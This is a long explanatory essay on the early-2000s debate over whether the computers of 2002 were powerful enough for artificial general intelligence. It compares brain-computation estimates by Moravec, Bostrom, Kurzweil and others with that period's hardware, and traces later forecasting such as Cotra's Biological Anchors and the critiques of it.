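# Was the Computing Power of 2002 Enough for Artificial General Intelligence? The Early Debate and the Later Evidence

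## What was the dispute about, and where did it take place?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the wide range of intellectual work a person can. Around 2002, a loose group of programmers, entrepreneurs and futurists argued by email about whether the computers of the day were powerful enough for AGI. If they were, only the right program was missing, and a small team might write it at any time. Otherwise, AGI would have to wait for faster machines, however good anyone's ideas were.

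In June 2002 Mike Deering, a subscriber to one of their mailing lists, thought that the usual estimates of the brain's computing power were far too high, and concluded that the "$1000 desk top of 2002" was at most three doublings, or a factor of eight, away from human-level problem solving. Computer speeds were doubling every eighteen months to two years, so this implied a human-level desktop between about 2006 and 2008, provided someone had the software. Leitl (2002), in *Re: The Human Brain*, answered the same day that Deering was confusing "crunch", meaning raw computing, with a generally intelligent system, and had ignored the problem of how anyone would arrive at the program.

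Most university researchers were working on narrower problems. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that the "vast bulk" of the field did "narrow AI", meaning programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem proving. General intelligence had been the field's original aim, but they said its reputation was now close to that of the perpetual motion machine. They were building a rival system, which gave them a reason to describe the mainstream this way. But the mainstream's defenders did not deny that the field had turned to narrow problems, and they thought the change had made it more rigorous.

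### Three mailing lists

The oldest of the three lists belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1990, according to *The Subculture*, a history of the movement. One of the founders recalled in a comment at Roots of Progress that they were two graduate students with no money. The Extropians list opened in 1991. Its subscribers wanted technology to remove the limits of human biology, and The Observer (1995) described the movement as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney among the members. It also names Marvin Minsky, a founder of academic AI, so the lists and the universities were not completely separate. AI was one of many subjects on the list. Yudkowsky (1999),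 in *LIST*, a page introducing an offshoot list, praised the "concentrated future shock" but reported a recurring complaint that nobody discussed what to do now.

Deering and Leitl had their exchange on the second list, SL4, which Eliezer Yudkowsky ran. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling an idea about the future is. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, was founded that July. SL4 was moderated and had a narrower scope than its parent list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to rehashing the basics. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant recalls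 that people talked about all kinds of wild ideas on SL4 and that AGI was the big one.

Ben Goertzel started the third, the AGI list, for people who were designing such systems or wanted to. Goertzel later dated the list to 2004 but must have misremembered, because its archive contains posts by Goertzel from November 2002.

Few of the people who built AGI systems and wrote on these lists had the support of a university laboratory. Goertzel had worked at a company, Webmind, from 1997 to 2000. Peter Voss, an electronics engineer turned software entrepreneur, ran another, Adaptive AI. Voss (2002), in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, advertised for one or two people, whose pay would come mostly in equity "and satisfaction". The posts were not peer reviewed, and people answered each other bluntly and within hours. Leitl, for example, told anyone who thought a person could lose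 half the brain without deficits to "put down that glass pipe". The archives are therefore excellent evidence of what these people believed and how they reasoned, but facts about neurons or chips have to come from other sources.

### Where the name came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" spread from a book that several of them were planning. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, had used "Real AI" for programs with general intelligence and autonomy. When Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began collecting chapters from AGI designers, "Real AI" became the book's working title. One of the chapters was Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, whose manuscript is marked "To appear in" *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

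Goertzel wrote in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that "Real AI" had seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. By his account, Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Voss remembers it a little differently, and said in an interview with the podcast InTechnology that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the term together in 2002.

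The date is probably a few months late. Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, a message to the Extropians list on 23 December 2001, invited people to hear about an "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)". *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction by another contributor, Wang (2007), also dates the start of work on the book to 2001. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used the phrase before any of them, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races that Goertzel heard of only years later.

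### The machines of 2002

People in the early debate usually measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. A good desktop of 2002 ran at a few thousand MIPS. Later writers on AI count FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s, the number of these per second. MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because one instruction may perform several arithmetic operations or only move a number.

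The machine's speed in FLOP/s can be estimated roughly from its parts. Processors in machines of about $1,000 commonly ran at 2 billion cycles per second. Such a processor could do two operations per cycle on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use, or four on shorter ones, which gives a peak of 4 or 8 billion FLOP/s. Ordinary programs got a fraction of that. The machine had perhaps half a gigabyte of memory, which delivered 8 bytes at a time, 266 million times a second, or about 2.1 gigabytes per second. These are round numbers for typical parts, not measurements of a particular computer.

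Leitl reminded Deering of that last figure, the memory bandwidth. A processor can only work on data that has reached it from memory. At 2.1 gigabytes per second, this desktop needed about a quarter of a second to read through its half gigabyte once. A program that had to read all of that memory at every step could therefore take only about four steps a second, even with a faster processor.

Someone with more money could link desktops together. Sixteen of them cost about $16,000 plus the network and in theory had sixteen times the speed and memory of one. But a cheap office network of the time carried about 12.5 megabytes per second, so a cluster suited jobs that could be split into nearly separate pieces.

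The fastest computer of 2002 was the Earth Simulator in Yokohama, which the Japanese electronics company NEC built for climate research and which opened that March. Habata, Yokokawa and Kitawaki, in *The Earth Simulator System*, describe 640 nodes of eight processors, each processor capable of 8 billion FLOP/s. The machine had a peak speed of 41 trillion FLOP/s and reached 35.86 trillion on Linpack, the standard test, which involves solving a very large set of linear equations. Any two nodes could exchange data at 12.3 gigabytes per second, about a thousand times the rate of the office network. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* gives the cost as 60 billion yen, around half a billion dollars at the time, and the speed as almost five times that of the previous record holder.

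| Machine of 2002 | Peak speed, 64-bit numbers | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 desktop (typical parts) | 4 billion FLOP/s | 0.5 GB | 2.1 GB/s |
| Cluster of 16 such desktops | 64 billion FLOP/s | 8 GB | 34 GB/s in total |
| Earth Simulator | 41 trillion FLOP/s | 10,000 GB | 164,000 GB/s in total |

So the phrase "existing computers" covered machines whose computing power differed by a factor of about ten thousand. This matters for Deering's claim because some of them were already faster than a desktop three doublings better, which would have had a peak of 32 billion FLOP/s. The small cluster had twice that, and the Earth Simulator had more than a thousand times as much. If Deering was right and the work could be split across machines, enough computing power was already available in 2002 for the price of a car, and nobody had to wait until 2006.

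### Enough for what?

"Enough" also had more than one meaning, and people on the lists did not always say which they meant.

Here, a computer is *enough to run* AGI if it could run a finished AGI program at a useful speed, supposing such a program existed.

A locksmith who understands a combination lock's mechanism but doesn't know the code can open it in at most sixty tries by turning one dial at a time and feeling for the digit where it gives. Computers are *enough to develop* AGI if researchers who understood the problem could use them to build, train and test the program. The researchers would make many failed attempts along the way, and each would use computing time.

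Someone who knows nothing about locks has a million combinations to try, which takes 23 days without sleep at two seconds each. *Enough to search* means the computer could find the program in the same way, by simulated evolution or trial and error, without anyone understanding why it works.

Developing an AGI takes more computing than running one, because developers must run versions of the program repeatedly, and a blind search takes far more still, because it runs vastly more versions. A computer too slow to run AGI is therefore in practice too slow to develop or find it, but a computer fast enough to run AGI may still be too slow for either. Even if Deering was not "wildly overoptimistic" about the desktop, Leitl wrote, there remained a "bootstrap issue", because finding a program that does impressive things with modest computing might itself take a great deal of computing. Deering could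 therefore be right about running AGI even if no one in 2002 could have produced it.

Voss (2002) took a different position in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter in the same book, arguing that the technology of the time was adequate for engineering AGI. This was a claim about development. Yet Voss dismissed design by evolution as "extremely inefficient", both in nature and in computing, and proposed to engineer the system's abilities deliberately.

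### Enough hardware and a missing idea

The claims that the hardware was enough and that an insight was missing are compatible, and many people held both. Voss expressed both in one sentence about current technology: it was adequate "given the right design", and nobody had yet shown that they had that design.

The first claim nearly implies the second. Nobody had AGI in 2002, so anyone who thought the computers were sufficient had to explain its absence some other way. A missing idea was the obvious candidate, though years of unfinished programming could also explain it. The reverse does not hold, because researchers may lack both an idea and the machines to use it on. Leitl leaned toward this view in replying to Deering.

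The dispute involved two separate questions. One was whether the hardware was enough, or whether it was so limited that no program, however ingenious, could have produced AGI on those machines. The other was whether an insight was missing, or whether known methods would do, given faster machines or more work. A person could take either side of each question, but anyone who thought nothing at all was lacking would have had to explain why AGI did not yet exist.

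The two sides of the hardware question also carry different burdens of proof. Those who say a computer is powerful enough to run AGI are claiming that a suitable program exists, even if nobody has found it. One working program would prove them right, but fifty years of failed programs cannot prove them wrong, since those may all have been the wrong programs. Those who disagree are claiming that no possible program would work, and nobody in 2002 had a way to prove that for human-level intelligence. Both sides therefore had to argue indirectly, most often by comparison with the brain.

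### No agreed finish line

The answer also depends on what counts as AGI, which nobody has settled. Pennachin and Goertzel asked their contributors only to be clear about which notion of intelligence they were using. They themselves defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, while Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

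The choice of definition has consequences for hardware. Another contributor, Marcus Hutter, had described AIXI, an idealised program that needs unlimited computing power. AIXI is the most intelligent system in the book by Goertzel's definition, but it is not intelligent at all by Wang's, which requires a system to cope with limited resources. Pennachin and Goertzel tried to separate the two ideas with an imaginary machine IQ test. A program that scores 500 on 5,000 computers has more intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single computer, but less "efficient intelligence".

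In the February 2026 version of the introduction, Wang still finds no consensus and concludes that announcements of AGI's arrival are "only personal opinions". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that prominent computer scientists think language models have already reached AGI.

Whether the computers of 2002 were powerful enough depends mostly on the level of intelligence in question, since a desktop could be ample for animal-level ability but far too weak for human-level problem solving. Voss counted a system as general if it could learn new things across many domains, however little it knew. The prototype Voss described aimed at roughly the ability of an animal, leaving language and abstract thought for later. Deering was talking about human-level problem solving, such as designing molecular machines.

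## How much computing was a brain thought to need, and how close were the machines of 2002?

The human brain was the only known example of general intelligence, so people estimating the hardware AGI would need usually tried to work out how much computing the brain does. These estimates cover how much computing would be enough to run AGI and exclude the computing used to develop it. The best-known estimate in 2002 came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

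### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina suited Moravec because engineers had already written programs that do much the same job. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the rest of the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot vision programs find edges and movements in video. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, compared the two in four steps:

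1. The retina processes images of about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A vision program takes about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 MIPS, which is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

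The third step is the loosest. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume is therefore at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. The factor of 100,000 is a round number above that minimum. The step also assumes that a cubic millimetre of retina does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of any other part of the brain. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

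Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, criticised the extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which is only 1,000 to 10,000 times greater in the brain than in the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But this smaller multiplier actually lowers the estimate, to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Moravec answered that volume was the better guide, because evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size. He admitted that the retina might mislead in either direction, since the need to be thin and transparent could have made it either unusually efficient or unusually constrained.

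The figure also depends on very good software. Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 a second. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons do together without simulating each one. Engineers had such programs for the retina but not for the parts of the brain that reason and use language, so the estimate relied on a good deal of insight they still lacked.

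### Had hardware set the pace of AI?

Moravec (1998) thought that AI had so far advanced about as fast as its computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he listed what robot vision had managed at each speed. A program could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a grey patch through a scene with 10 MIPS, as smart bombs did, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. Programs that read print or recognised speech had also improved as computers got faster.

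An obvious difficulty was that computers had become enormously cheaper between 1960 and 1990 while AI had improved rather little. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, blamed shrinking budgets. AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each fall in budget cancelled the gain in speed per dollar, so AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Personal computers then reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and more than 100 in 1997, and in those years robots began to drive across the country.

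Chess was the visible exception to the stall, because large companies paid for special machines. Moravec also used chess to check the retina calculation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the chess work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate for a human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two evenly matched, as they nearly were. But there is no independent evidence for that fraction. If Kasparov applied a three-thousandth, the same match would support an estimate for the brain a hundred times higher.

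The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in the peer commentary. First, he said that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they expected processing power to hold them back. They had chosen areas where they thought their programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with that. Second, Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any AI researcher. If it depended on the typical computer, funders could make AI advance much faster by dismissing nearly all the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec had to show how fast that machine had been between 1960 and 1990.

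Moravec illustrated this second objection with a simple model. He assumed that an ordinary AI workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would then have enough computing power in year 20. If the same budget bought supercomputers for ten researchers instead, they would have enough in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a considerable retreat, because in the model AI needs both fast computers and many discoveries. The two had grown together for decades, so the historical record can't show which of them was limiting AI.

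Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher in Poland, was surprised at so much emphasis on speed. He pointed to the Fifth Generation project, Japan's large AI programme of the 1980s, which had stressed how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but had achieved little.

### Counting synapses and measuring energy

Other people counted the brain's parts. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each (junctions where one neuron signals to another), 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low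 end of the range.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2023. Bostrom's figure, before rounding, is about twelve times as high. Bostrom assumed five times as many synapses and half the rate, and counted five bits where Kurzweil counted one calculation.

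Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used the brain's power supply to estimate an upper limit on its computing. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre by jumping between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell must then recharge. The membrane acts as a capacitor of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads at 0.11 volts, and the energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, so one jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain consumes about 25 watts, of which Merkle allowed 10 for useful computing. Dividing 10 watts by the energy per jump gives at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

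To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses, which textbooks didn't usually give. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. At a millisecond per synapse, the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row in that time, while travelling perhaps 100 millimetres. So there is roughly one synapse per millimetre, and a jump corresponds to about one synapse operation. Merkle also tried a direct synapse count, which gave 10¹⁶, and a version of the retina argument, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

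The energy argument gives an upper limit on how many signals a brain can send, whatever they are for. It can't show how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce each signal's effect, or whether AGI needs that many signals.

Most of the gap between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and the synapse counts comes from different assumptions about software. Counting synapses makes sense if a program has to simulate every one of them, whereas Moravec's retina-based figure makes sense if somebody understands groups of neurons well enough to replace them with code that needs less computation. Bostrom pointed out that engineers might have to build a whole working brain before they could find out which details to leave out, in which case the reduction in computing would come only after human-level AI already existed.

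### The estimates against the machines

The table below compares these figures with the peak speeds of the $1,000 desktop and the Earth Simulator. It treats an instruction, a synapse operation and a FLOP as equal, which they aren't, so only the rough size of each gap is meaningful.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Desktop (4 billion FLOP/s) | Earth Simulator (41 trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
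| Merkle, low end | 10¹³ | 2,500 times too slow | 4 times faster than necessary |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 25,000 times too slow | 2.4 times too slow |
| Merkle, energy limit | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 500,000 times too slow | 49 times too slow |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 million times too slow | 490 times too slow |
| Bostrom, high end | 10¹⁷ | 25 million times too slow | 2,400 times too slow |

By all of these estimates, a desktop had far too little computing power. Moravec's figure, one of the lowest, put it between fourteen and fifteen doublings short. At one doubling every eighteen months to two years, desktops would close that gap sometime between 2024 and 2031. Deering had claimed that the usual estimates were inflated and that the gap was three doublings at most. For that to be true, even Moravec's figure had to be about 3,000 times too high.

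The Earth Simulator came much closer, so the choice of units matters. Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, converted MIPS to FLOP/s with a formula fitted to real computers, which puts Moravec's 100 million MIPS at about 30 trillion FLOP/s. The Earth Simulator had reached 35.86 trillion FLOP/s on the Linpack test. By that conversion, one computer in the world in 2002 already matched Moravec's estimate for the brain.

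Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100,000 gigabytes, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The Earth Simulator had a tenth of that and the desktop had 1/200,000, so both machines were further from the brain in memory than in speed.

The forecasts of the late 1990s did well on one point, the growth in supercomputer speed. Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 trillion operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, so human-equivalent hardware might exist "as early as 2004". A little over four years after December 1997, the Earth Simulator was 27 times as fast as that machine, slightly ahead of the pace needed to reach 10¹⁴ by 2004.

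But Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before researchers working on general AI would have such a machine to themselves. Moravec doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to making one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected AI to arrive only once such machines were cheap, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

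### What a brain's worth of computing cost in March 2002

On 27 March 2002 Dani Eder posted a price calculation, *Hardware Progress*, to SL4. Leitl forwarded it the same day to a mailing list about Beowulf clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. Eder (2002) priced a computer with a 1.3-gigahertz AMD processor, 1.5 gigabytes of memory, two hard disks and four network cards at $710. He put the processor at 1.375 FLOP per cycle, or about 1.8 billion FLOP/s, so a billion FLOP/s cost $397.

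Eder used an estimate of 100 trillion FLOP/s for human-level AI, the same as Moravec's, and called it optimistic. At $397 per billion FLOP/s, about 56,000 computers would cost $39.7 million and provide that much computing power.

Eder then asked when such a machine would be cheaper than a person. A technical professional cost $120,000 a year. A computer could work five times as many productive hours and had five years to pay for itself, so it was worth 5 × 5 × $120,000, or $3 million. To reach this "economic crossover", prices had to fall by a factor of thirteen, which Eder called about 3.5 doublings. He expected this within four years, because AMD planned chips for 2006 that he thought would cut costs twentyfold.

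Other engineers disputed the twentyfold cut that same day. In *Hardware Progress*, Wasshuber (2002), writing from a Texas Instruments address, expected a factor of two to five at most by 2006, too little to reach the crossover. Robert Brown, a physicist at Duke University, expected processors at the same price to become 8 to 32 times faster in four years.

In a reply titled *Hardware Progress*, Brown (2002) raised more basic doubts about the exercise. Brown considered intelligence a problem that was "still algorithmic" because nobody knew how it worked. If somebody did, existing computers might turn out to be capable of it. Brown also objected to Eder's arithmetic, since slow memory could cut a processor's real speed to a quarter of Eder's figure or less. The network would also matter far more than the processors if the parts of an intelligent program had to exchange data constantly, as the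 parts of a brain seem to.

The Earth Simulator suggests how much it would have cost to meet this objection. It cost around half a billion dollars for 41 trillion FLOP/s, about thirty times as much per unit of peak speed as Eder's cluster. Much of the difference came from custom processors, fast memory and a fast network, none of which Eder's $39.7 million would have bought.

By January 2003 Eder had widened his estimate of the computing required to between 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion FLOP/s, the same range as Bostrom's. At March 2002 prices, the top of that range would have cost about $40 billion. Eder now thought affordable hardware was 5 to 20 years away. He added seven years for people to put it to use, which dated the Singularity to between 2015 and 2030.

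### How Moravec's estimate grew

Moravec's own estimate had changed since his first attempt in the early 1970s, which he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). That attempt compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and gave about 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers then had machines that performed 10⁶, and most of them thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of the field, held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec imagined wiring together a million of Intel's new one-chip computers for a few billion dollars, in a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

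In the mid-1980s he switched to the retina and multiplied by the ratio of neuron counts, which gave 10¹³. In the 1990s he multiplied by the ratio of volumes, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. The estimate rose a hundredfold in about twenty years.

Moravec gave sensible reasons for each change, but his results moved by a factor of 100 as he improved the method. That is too much variation to settle whether the Earth Simulator, which fell short by a factor of 2.4, was fast enough. The Earth Simulator had already passed the figures of the 1970s and 1980s by a wide margin. Large computers were also becoming cheap. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10¹³ operations a second, enough to meet the 1980s estimate.

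Grace calculated that by 2015, enough computing to match the 1990s estimate cost about $3 an hour. Grace observed that if the estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so at least one of those two assumptions was wrong. Grace also collected much higher figures from a 2008 study in which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to copy a particular brain in detail. They estimated that simulating the firing of its neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and simulating its chemistry as well would take 10²⁵.

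The most thorough later survey is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith used the earlier methods together: scaling up from a region that engineers can imitate, as Moravec did; adding up the work of the synapses, as Bostrom and Kurzweil did; and finding limits from the brain's energy use and internal communication. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The 10¹⁵ figure is only ten times Moravec's estimate, but it is 24 times the speed of the Earth Simulator and 250,000 times that of the desktop.

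### From running a mind to training one

All these figures are for running a finished mind. Modern AI systems must first be trained, which takes far more computing than answering one query afterwards. In a 2020 draft report usually known as *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore used the brain to estimate the computing needed for training. In the terms of the old debate, this was the amount needed to develop a mind, rather than to run one.

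The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra made several guesses at how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning roughly one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The most natural guess assumed a model that computes about as much as a brain. The computing needed to train it also depends on how far ahead it must plan, because a system that learns from tasks lasting months gets feedback far later than one that learns from tasks lasting seconds. For the highest guess, Cotra added up the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, as an estimate of how much would be enough to find such an AI by search.

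She then took a weighted average of the guesses and estimated when someone would be able to afford that much computing. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The amount of computing developers could buy was growing steadily, and better algorithms were reducing the FLOP needed for the same result. Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), puts her estimated chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

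### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that no calculation of this kind can predict when AGI will arrive. He wrote the objection as an imaginary conversation, first with Moravec in 1988 and finally with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first of these on a graph, but nobody could plot the other two, and not knowing either one was enough to make the prediction unreliable.

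Yudkowsky compared computing with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that chips and brains use power in completely different ways. He expected them to use computation just as differently. He thought comparing operations per second seemed more reasonable only because people knew less about that difference.

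Yudkowsky also thought that brain-based estimates of the computing power AGI must need were too high. Neurons are slow, so a brain has to use billions of cells in parallel for some tasks that a fast chip could do in sequence with less total work. Evolution had also had little time to make general intelligence efficient. His imaginary opponents replied that he couldn't call an estimate both uninformative and predictably too high. Yudkowsky conceded that they were partly right and separated the two claims. He thought the method gave very little information about dates, and he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did for other reasons.

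Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make, about how transformative AI would be developed and how directly the report's computing figures translated into dates. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had found but still thought the method useful for setting limits on the date. This answers the charge of false precision, but the limits depend on the same growth rates as the estimate, so an error in one of those rates moves both.

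### Which parameter was wrong

By early 2026 one of those rates, the yearly gain from better algorithms, had turned out to be badly wrong. Alexander no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, and Cotra had already moved her estimate to about 2040 in 2022. Alexander's account draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the rates in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of it against measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But they had assumed that algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was 200%, a tripling.

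Taking computing and algorithms together, the two models had what developers could effectively do growing 3.6 times a year, while the measured rate was 10.7 times. A rough calculation shows how much each error mattered. Suppose that in 2020 AI was a factor of a trillion short, which is the scale of gap that Alexander mentions, and that the rates stay constant. (Cotra let hers vary, so this won't reproduce her dates.)

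| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (forecast) | 1.3 times (forecast) | 22 |
| 3.6 times (measured) | 1.3 times (forecast) | 18 |
| 2.8 times (forecast) | 3.0 times (measured) | 13 |
| 3.6 times (measured) | 3.0 times (measured) | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone removes nine of the 22 years, and correcting the computing alone removes four. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this agrees with current opinion, which is somewhat reassuring about the model, though current opinion could also be wrong.

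Cotra had warned that she had studied this part least. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing required for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later work found much faster progress at the frontier, where more improvements remained to be made, than on an easy image task.

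Yudkowsky was right that growing knowledge would change the predicted date, and right to expect AGI sooner than the report's forecast. But he expected the change to come from a new kind of AI that no efficiency rate could capture. He also suspected that the methods behind GPT-3 would stall not far beyond it, but they did not. Alexander finds that progress has mostly followed the measured trends. He counts only one real departure from them since 2020, when developers learned around 2024 to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies. He considers this too small to be the change Yudkowsky had in mind, though someone who counts it as a new method would judge the argument more in Yudkowsky's favour.

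In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander reported a problem that David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of his blog, had found with the link to the brain itself. The link depended on Cotra's estimate that an AI of 2020 would be less efficient than the brain by a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI methods of 2020 and would have given almost the same factor in 2000, when nobody knew how to build anything like GPT-3.

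## Who argued that existing machines were already enough, and on what grounds?

A desktop of 2002 was thousands or millions of times too slow to run AGI, according to every estimate based on the human brain. Anyone who thought existing machines were enough had to explain why these estimates were too high or didn't matter. People on the Extropians list had already argued about this after Davis (1999) asked, in *Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, whether the computers of the day could support a "self-enhancing AI".

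### The thread of February 1999

Davis told readers to ignore the software, electricity, money and cooling. He asked whether enough memory and processors would fit into a space small enough that signal delays between them would not slow the machine down. He imagined a disc, half hardware and half coolant channels, large enough for a seed AI (a program that starts out less able than a person and improves its own design) and the superintelligence it would become. The superintelligence would have a thousand times as many synapses as a person, each firing a thousand times as fast, giving it the computing power of a million brains. He wondered whether the disc would be a hundred metres across or five kilometres.

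Billy Brown, another subscriber, started from the fastest neural hardware he knew of, Genobyte's CAM-Brain Machine. Its 72 reconfigurable chips held 1,152 simplified neurons that could each update 10 million times a second. Real neurons are far slower, so the machine could share its circuits among 37 million neurons and still update each one about 300 times a second. Brown thought fast optical links could join about 200 of these machines closely enough to act as one network of roughly a billion neurons. He thought a couple of years' work on a special network might raise that to a trillion, at a cost of several billion dollars.

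A human brain has about a tenth as many neurons as Brown's machine, but each probably does much more than one of the machine's simplified neurons. Brown therefore judged the machine roughly equal to one brain. That made Davis's superintelligence far too expensive, because a million such machines would have cost thousands of trillions of dollars. But Brown also concluded, almost in passing, that a government could have bought human-level hardware in 1999.

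Yudkowsky replied the same day that the answer was yes in the literal sense. He bet that, with all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software, he could run something able to improve itself until it could invent new hardware. He thought a single supercomputer might run a seed AI in 2020 at the earliest, and a Beowulf cluster in 2010. A "super-Beowolf", meaning a large part of the Internet working as one parallel computer, could do it immediately "if we had the software".

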